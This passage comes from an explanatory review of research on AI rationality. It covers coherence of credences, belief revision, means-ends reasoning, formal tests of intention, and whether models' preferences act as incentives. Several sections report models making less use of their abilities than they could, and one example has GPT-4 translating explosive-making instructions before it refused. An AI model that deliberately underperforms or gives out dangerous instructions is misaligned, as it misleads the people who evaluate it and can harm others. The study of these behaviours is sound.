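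Developers have since released more capable models, and these results don't show whether cycles keep getting rarer in them. The most capable models in *AI Revealed Preferences* are GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and *Incoherent Values?* tested two of these three. GPT-5.5 only judged the ladders. Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters, and Buchanan and Foster left out reasoning models.

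## Are the beliefs of trained models consistent?

The probabilities of small transformers trained on data from one simple random process are almost exactly consistent. Language models trained on human text are much less consistent. Their answers to related questions often conflict, and they revise their answers badly, but the strongest models mostly act in line with the probabilities they report. These inconsistencies are inconsistencies of belief only if language models have beliefs.

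### Whether there are beliefs to test

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model's ability to reliably name the capital of France is not enough to show that it knows, and therefore believes, that the capital is Paris. We can learn about France from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. The researchers grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs.

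On this account, a belief differs from other representations in its standard of correctness. Someone who believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, but someone who only imagines it is not. The standard for the internal states of a purely pre-trained model is how well they help predict the training text. If a simplified and false picture of the world predicted the text best, states that encoded it would meet this standard. So these states aren't beliefs, even when they are accurate.

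Later training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help produce truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think such states may well be beliefs. They say the same of models connected to the world through a camera, and of models whose developers deliberately chose true training text.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection that raters reward what they believe to be true. A model that repeats a misconception shared by all its raters does everything the training selected for. They reply only that human perception raises a similar puzzle, since it may connect us to how things appear rather than how they are. They also acknowledge that a fine-tuned model has two conflicting standards. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing at truthfulness or succeeding at modelling contradictory text.

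*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes a rival view, interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, how a system was trained is irrelevant, so even a purely pre-trained model could have beliefs, and experiments on its behaviour could settle whether it does.

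### Reading credences from token probabilities

To test probabilistic constraints, we need a number for how strongly a model believes a claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which takes the number from the model's answers to "Is it the case that $p$?" Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of every answer that assents, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ the total for every answer that dissents. The model's credence in $p$ is

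$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

Suppose we ask a model whether it will rain tomorrow, and it gives a total probability of 0.49 to assenting answers, 0.21 to dissenting answers and 0.30 to evasions such as "I can't predict the weather". Its credence in rain is $0.49/(0.49+0.21)=0.7$. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent keeps the evasions from making its credence look too low. If we then ask whether it will stay dry, and assent and dissent each get 0.4, its credence in no rain is 0.5. The two credences sum to 1.2. The definition has to allow this, because otherwise no model could violate the constraint that they sum to one.

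The method measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie. It may also mislead for a model that only predicts text. If 70% of writers would answer "yes" with complete confidence and the rest would answer "no" equally confidently, the best prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, although no writer is 70% sure.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a model's probabilities are its credences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a belief-like representation to be coherent, including across rewordings of the same claim, but argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify one. For example, a model could assign perfectly coherent probabilities to events in a novel without those probabilities being its beliefs about the world.

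### De Finetti's bet

In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a version of the Dutch book argument, which treats credences as prices. An agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20p whether or not it rains. If its credences were instead 0.3 and 0.5, a trader could buy both tickets from it for 80p and collect £1.

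De Finetti proved in general that an agent that buys and sells at its own prices is safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if those prices obey the laws of probability. The examples illustrate why incoherent prices are unsafe. Coherent prices are safe because the average gain on each ticket, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, is zero. The average gain on any collection of tickets is therefore also zero, so no collection can lose money in every possible case, since its average gain would then be negative.

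The argument assumes that credences set the prices at which the agent trades. A language model with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 might refuse the tickets. Hofweber and colleagues therefore rely on an argument about accuracy, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It penalises each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
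|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case, and that no alternative is more accurate than a coherent set in every case. The argument applies only to a system that aims at the truth. For a system that aims to predict what people write, 0.7 and 0.5 might be the best numbers.

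### Exact Bayesian beliefs in small transformers

Predicting text and tracking the truth require the same probabilities when a single known process generates all the text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C. The process that generated the strings has three hidden states, which we can also call A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then prints the letter of its current state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

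An ideal observer can't see the state but can work out its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

| Letters seen so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

If $\eta$ is a row of this table and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between each pair of states and printing letter $x$, the next row is

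$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new row sum to one.

Shai and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next letter. They then used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final internal state. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly two percentage points. The error fell as training progressed, and a regression fitted to 20% of the strings worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which string, the regression could no longer predict them.

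A second process printed two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both predict 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they hold different beliefs about the bits after that. The network represented such situations differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). This information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

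Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates these probabilities. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, using a one-layer transformer trained on the same family of letter processes. Bayes' rule works through letters one at a time, but attention handles all earlier letters at once. They found that attention approximately adds a separate correction for each letter, with smaller corrections for letters further back. For the string A, A in the process above, their formula gives 129% for state A and −14% for each of the others. The next stage of the network turns these impossible values into values close to the exact beliefs.

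This is a good candidate for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Nobody stated Bayes' rule in the training code or data, and the same mechanism processes every string. The network could have memorised its training data, though, because there are only 59,049 different ten-letter strings and it trained on at least 64 million samples.

Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested networks on tasks too large to memorise. In one kind, a network has to infer a one-to-one mapping from examples. With ten symbols there are about 3.6 million possible mappings, and after three examples an exact reasoner gives each of the seven unused symbols a probability of 1/7. Small transformers matched the exact answers to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while the errors of simpler networks with similar capacity were orders of magnitude larger. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference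 in LLMs* (2025) summarises the same line of work but gives a looser error limit of 0.1 bits for the mapping task.

### Why human text gives less consistency

In these experiments, consistent probabilities are the best way to reduce the training error. A network with a wrong estimate of the hidden state predicts later letters worse, which raises its error in every batch of data. Training on human text penalises inconsistency much less directly, because a question about rain and a question about dry weather usually occur in different documents by different authors. Shai and colleagues also point out that for natural language, a full set of ideal beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so any version inside the network must be compressed.

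Training a model on a narrow subject does not ensure that its beliefs are consistent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained models from scratch on an artificial language that can only state the order of 200 objects. The sentence "$a_1 R a_2$" places the first object before the second, and "$a_2 S a_1$" means the same thing. Four rules define consistency, one of which is that $a_1 R a_2$ and $a_2 R a_3$ together imply $a_1 R a_3$. Although the training texts were consistent, the models' degrees of belief were inconsistent overall. Betz and Richardson suggest that the cause may be a voting paradox, like the one that gave cyclic preferences to a perfect predictor of three groups of authors.

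Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts that expressed its provisional beliefs, and trained it further on those texts. Its beliefs gradually became more logically and probabilistically coherent. When they introduced new evidence, continued self-training updated related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without self-training, the models didn't maintain coherence nearly as well. One explanation is that self-training replaces many sources with one, so the answers a model gives in one text become evidence for the answers it gives in others. Betz and Richardson claim only that suitably trained language models can be rational, which one example is enough to establish.

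In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch on partly synthetic text. They varied this text and could measure how incoherent it was. According to Hofweber and colleagues' summary of the results, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text. This supports the view that inconsistent answers come at least partly from inconsistent data, and not only from an inability to represent consistent probabilities.

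Large language models may also become consistent about a narrow process while they read its output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether models that read a hidden process's output in their prompt develop the beliefs an ideal observer would have, and concludes that they do.

### Revising a belief

Changing one belief can make a consistent set of beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that a woman grew up in Paris. It gives her a 0.8 probability of speaking French if she did and 0.1 if she didn't, so its credence that she speaks French should be $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1=0.24$. If an editor raises the credence that she grew up in Paris to 0.95 and the conditional probabilities stay the same, the credence that she speaks French should rise to $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.1=0.765$. If it stays at 0.24, the edit has made the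 model's credences incoherent.

Hase and colleagues assessed edits against this Bayesian standard, and the methods they tested fell far short of it. Edits also spread poorly to related facts on RippleEdits, but Hase and colleagues controlled the training data, so they could determine what the related probabilities should have been. The failure is partly due to the editing methods. Hofweber and colleagues describe an edit as an outside modification rather than a response to evidence, though they hold that coherence norms still apply to the model afterwards.

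A fairer test of the model itself is to give it new information in the prompt. *AGM-Bench* (2026) did this with seven language models and 2,400 synthetic scenarios. The name refers to a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, which deals with full beliefs instead of probabilities. Suppose someone believes that a shop opens on Sundays and that Ben lives in Leeds, and then learns that the shop is closed on Sundays. Four of the theory's requirements are easy to illustrate:

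- Success: she now believes that the shop is closed on Sundays.
- Consistency: she no longer believes that it opens on Sundays.
- Inclusion: she adds nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs and the new one, such as that the shop is going bankrupt.
- Preservation, as the benchmark uses the term: she still believes that Ben lives in Leeds.

All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over successive revisions, they kept using retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on single revisions, but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated. These two models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Some violations of Inclusion may be sensible guesses from background knowledge, and *Study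 on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) notes that real situations may offer counterexamples to the theory's requirements. It is harder to defend dropping an unrelated belief, such as one about Ben because a shop has changed its hours.

Tests of probabilistic updating also find errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models tasks including a game of twenty questions and a simple problem about proteins whose answer can be calculated exactly. Models that answered without reasoning did not update accurately on either task. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which language models violated a different requirement. If a model gives heads a probability of 60% and then reads tosses sampled from its own predictions, its forecast can move up or down, but the average forecast should stay at 60%.

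### Reported probabilities and decisions

De Finetti assumed that an agent acts on its credences. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each of 200 patient descriptions per task, they asked a model for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They repeated this five times with GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

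Their main test doesn't require knowing how a model weighs different errors. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of a condition for each of 100 patients but diagnoses only 50 of them with it. If the reports contained all the information about the condition that affected the decisions, the condition should be equally common in both groups of 50. If 20 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 10 of the others do, the model used information in its decisions that was missing from its reports.

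All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by different amounts. Predicting the patient's true condition from both the decision and the reported probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the other three models. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was statistically compatible with zero. Decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as the reported probability rose. The trend was clearly right in nine combinations and clearly wrong in only one, Llama on fever.

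Models whose reported probabilities agreed well with their decisions did not necessarily report coherent probabilities. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient having high or normal blood pressure, and puts the risk of disease at 40% with high pressure and 30% with normal pressure, it should put the overall risk at 35%. The models usually violated such rules by much more than a simple statistical predictor trained on real frequencies did. No model was consistently best.

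A model can also fail the main test because it reports its credence imprecisely. If its credence is 34% and it reports 30%, its decision can reveal part of the four-point difference, even if it acts perfectly on its credence. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each answer as a noisy measurement of one underlying number. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions required a probability as the answer, and the other 13 required a decision.

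They inferred the underlying number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two underlying numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

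Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. For an agent that maximises expected value, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds, or to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. Such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

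This is the best evidence that attributing beliefs to current language models helps predict what they do, so an interpretationist can count it in favour of their having beliefs. But all 16 questions concern the same event, and none covers the probability that it won't happen. A model could answer them all perfectly and still have credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other, including whether those of competing possibilities sum to one. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue but often incoherent across separate conversations, so a trader would be more likely to sell such a model both of de Finetti's tickets by offering each in a new conversation.

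## Do trained agents take the means to their ends?

Trained agents often take the means to the goals people give them, but they also repeat actions that no longer serve those goals and fail to use abilities that would help. A successful run can't show whether an agent acts for the sake of its goal, because a habit can produce the same actions. A more informative test is to change the goal, or make the action unnecessary, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

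### Two versions of the requirement

Suppose Ana intends to hear a concert in Leeds tonight. The trains have stopped, and she believes that she can get there only by ordering a £300 taxi. On the narrow-scope version of the means-ends requirement, if she has this intention and this belief, rationality requires her to intend to order the taxi. On the wide-scope version, rationality only requires her to avoid having the intention and the belief without intending to order the taxi. If $E$ stands for intending the end, $B$ for believing that the means is necessary, $M$ for intending the means and $R$ for "rationality requires that", the two versions are

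$$\text{narrow: } (E\wedge B)\rightarrow R(M),\qquad \text{wide: } R\big((E\wedge B)\rightarrow M\big).$$

The versions differ if Ana decides that £300 is too much and gives up the concert. On the wide-scope version, she has done all that rationality required. On the narrow-scope version, as long as she intended to go, rationality required her to order the taxi. Giving up the concert ends that requirement, but she never complied with it.

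John Broome defended the wide-scope version, mainly because of cases where people have bad ends, such as a madman who intends to start a nuclear war. If the narrow-scope version is true and the requirements of rationality always give us reasons, the madman gives himself a reason to press the launch button just by intending the war. On the wide-scope version, he can comply by giving up that intention. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome said he believed that rationality gives us reasons but couldn't prove it.

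The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that at least some rational requirements have narrow scope. The wide-scope version treats every way of complying alike, so Ana could also comply by dropping her belief that she needs a taxi. But she can't sensibly conclude that she doesn't need a taxi from the fact that she hasn't ordered one. Kolodny avoided the problem of the madman by denying that rational requirements give us reasons. On his view, a requirement seems to have authority over Ana because she already believes she has good reason to do what it requires.

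A tester doesn't have to settle whether the requirement gives reasons, but the choice of version affects what counts as a failure. On the narrow-scope version, an agent is at fault whenever it has an end, believes a means is necessary for it, and doesn't take that means. On the wide-scope version, the agent can also meet the requirement by giving up the end. Suppose an agent walks past the key in a locked maze. The tester can open the exit to check whether the agent still has leaving as its end. If it leaves, it probably had that end all along, so if it knew it needed the key, it was incoherent on either version. If it stays, it may have dropped the end or never had it.

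### Making the goal worthless

Animal psychologists use a standard test called outcome devaluation to check whether an action depends on its goal. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, or by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride, as in experiments reviewed in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023). The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that pressed for the sake of the food should now press less than a rat whose food kept its value, while one that pressed out of habit should press about as much.

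Researchers often model the two cases with different calculations. A goal-directed policy works out the value of pressing from its consequences:

$$V(\text{press})=P(\text{food}\mid\text{press})\times u(\text{food}).$$

If pressing the lever yields food 90% of the time and food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. When the food becomes worthless, the value of pressing falls to 0 at once. A habitual policy instead stores the 0.9 it learned from past rewards and changes it only after pressing and observing the result. If each unrewarded press lowers the stored value by 10%, it takes seven presses to lose half of it. The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the rat can't learn at the lever that pressing now produces something unpleasant.

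Rats tend to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. The effect is less clear in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that goal-directed and habitual control can both contribute to the same action, and that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition rather than to stored reward values.

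Trained policies pose an extra problem. A rat can taste the food and feel full, but many reinforcement-learning agents never observe their reward. If a tester sets the reward for leaving a maze to zero and leaves the weights alone, the agent's observations stay the same. Its policy will therefore stay the same too, even if it plans every step. The tester has to make the change visible to the agent, as in these variations on the maze:

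| Change that the agent can observe | Habit of fetching the key | Means-ends policy |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions now are to stay inside | Fetches the key | Leaves the key |
| The exit is already open | Fetches the key | Walks straight out |
| A lever now opens the exit instead of the key | Fetches the key | Pulls the lever |

An agent that passes all three tests might still not plan. It could have learned separate responses to instructions, open doors and levers, especially if all of them appeared in training. This explanation is less likely if the agent also passes a test that combines these changes in a way that never occurred in training.

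Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents but have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding both for responses to cues. They would then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agents that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them.

An agent might keep responding because it has a strong habit or because it has poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome. A strong habit should appear only after long training and leave that knowledge intact, so disabling the pathway from cue to response should restore sensitivity to the outcome. Poor knowledge should cause continued responding even after brief training, and disabling the pathway shouldn't help. But researchers can disable the pathway only if they can separate it from the rest of the network.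 Behaviour alone is weak evidence because a language model's training text describes habits, and the model might reproduce the pattern from that text.

### Old actions under new instructions

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to running a devaluation test on language agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took situations from partway through household, science and online shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The prompt explicitly allowed the agents to ask for clarification, but GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses on household tasks, 37% on science tasks and 95% on shopping. The other four models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) also often acted without asking.

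On the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when the situation left a choice open. This difference could come from a habit triggered by cues in the situation. It could also come from a sensible guess about the goal, since someone who has picked up a book and walked to a shelf probably wants to put the book on the shelf.

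Liu and colleagues' second experiment avoids this ambiguity by giving the agent a new task for which the old action is wrong. For example, if the original task was to buy a blue product and the new one is to buy a red one, choosing blue again counts as persistence. They fine-tuned models on recorded actions for 800 steps and repeated the test at several points. In most settings, the models persisted with the old action more often later in training, as extensively trained rats do. Their attention to the task description also fell. Qwen3-4B persisted more after reinforcement learning as well.

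Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data allow a shortcut. If the recorded action is predictable from the situation, a model can predict it without checking the task. Training doesn't penalise this because the recorded action always fits the task. They added a penalty for predictions that become less sensitive to a change of task, and Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

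Training by reward needn't make an agent persist with a familiar action. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player. Before reward training, the models switched actions after a failure about as often as that player would. Reward training can't reinforce an action that the model never tries. Whether it made a model persist more after a failure depended on how often the right action already succeeded and on how much experience the training provided.

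### A formal test for intention

Devaluation requires the tester to guess the agent's goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can be used to check such guesses. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

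In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 80, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he wouldn't burn the garage, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still burn the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

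In general, an agent with policy $\pi$ and utility $U$ intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U\ \text{with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big],$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to a larger set that meets this condition.

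Using sets allows an agent to have several reasons for an action. Suppose Alice values a donation at 5 for the help it gives, 4 for how it makes her look and 3 for the tax deduction, and it costs her 6. Donating is worth $5+4+3-6=6$. If she could get one of these benefits without donating, donating would still be better than keeping her money, because the largest benefit is worth only 5. If she could get any two, keeping her money would be at least as good, because together they are worth at least 7. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it is worth nothing to her and the pairs are sufficient without it.

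The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because if it were guaranteed to have them, it could skip getting them. But the definition doesn't give us a direct test of means-ends coherence, because Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. If an agent walks past the key and never leaves the maze, its action doesn't cause it to escape, so the definition doesn't count it as intending to escape by that action. To describe an agent that plans to leave but neglects the key, we need the concept of an intention for the future.

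### Intentions in CoinRun and GPT-4

The definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which testers usually can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which testers fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises expected utility under every such intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. Real systems satisfy these assumptions approximately at best.

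Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to existing experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then placed a coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many positions changed course to collect them, which Ward and colleagues count as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

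The first agent might have intended to reach the end of the level, or it might just have had a habit of running right. Both explanations predict what it did when the coin moved. Testing it on a level that ends on the left would distinguish between them, provided that the agent could recognise the end.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a few conversations. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help. In another test, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 gave hints until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept giving hints.

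GPT-4 also seemed to take a means to this end. When told in the prompt that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Once the user did, it moved on to "banana".

These are single demonstrations, and changing a prompt can have several effects at once. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. A useful control would name the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it.

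### Lack of ability and failure to use it

An agent can also fail to take the means to its end because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* therefore scores a model by comparing its performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities.

The main tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Suppose two of the blocks are 8 cm and 8.5 cm tall. If the model measures each once and compares the readings, it has about a 33% chance of judging the shorter block to be taller. Averaging 16 measurements of each block reduces this chance to about 4%.

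To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding these recorded errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the model's real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, it had measured less accurately than it could. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the chosen towers despite random disturbances, and combining all of these skills.

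The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. The drop wasn't due to longer prompts. A prompt to "really go for it" helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

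Low ability doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The ranking of models was also fairly stable across tasks, which suggests the score measures something general about a model.

The missing measurements have other possible explanations. A model may not recognize how a subtask contributes to the whole, although the researchers' reading of the logs makes this unlikely in most cases. Training may also have given models competing goals, such as finishing quickly or keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring to serve such a goal may be coherent, just as Ana is when she decides the taxi costs too much. And a model might believe that one measurement is enough, since more measurements help but aren't strictly necessary.

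Persistence can mislead in the other direction. The researchers found that weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating the same measurement. That looks like dedication if we only count measurements, but it could be a habit.

Gathering more information also helps only if the agent can use it. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that training could raise the reward Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct earned without making it gather more information. When the researchers kept the model's actions the same but gave it a better way to update its beliefs, informative actions correlated much more strongly with reward. If a model can't learn much from the answers to its questions, training is unlikely to reinforce asking them. A tester might then mistake the model's difficulty in using information for a lack of effort.

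Internal activations offer another way to look for unused abilities. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, gave three models a maze on a 5-by-5 grid, where they could see only neighbouring squares but remembered earlier ones. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations, to rank the available moves by distance to the goal. These were the results for individual decisions:

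| Model | Probe right, chosen move wrong | Probe wrong, chosen move right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 34.2% | 0.2% |

So the models often had enough information to choose a better move, but this doesn't show that they ranked the moves. Luo and colleagues trained the probe to find the best move, so it might combine information about the maze that the model never combines. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Shifting them based on how they normally vary with an action's value worked better, and raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average reward in a simulated shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

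### When preferences don't act as incentives

The block tasks assign the model a goal. We can also ask whether a model, without being told to, works towards outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit a utility function to each model's choices among outcomes, which concerned saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome.

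They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese passages into English. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. Each comparison paired two texts for the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

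If the models wrote better for outcomes they preferred, the texts for high-ranked outcomes should have won more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so a small effect remains possible.

The same procedure did detect other influences on quality:

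| Change to the prompt | Win rate | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 combinations |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% | Not applicable: quality fell |

The effort instructions show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the differences between outcomes were too small to matter. Larger differences in fitted utility didn't reliably predict a larger advantage, and even promising to save 1,000 people led to no better results than stating no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

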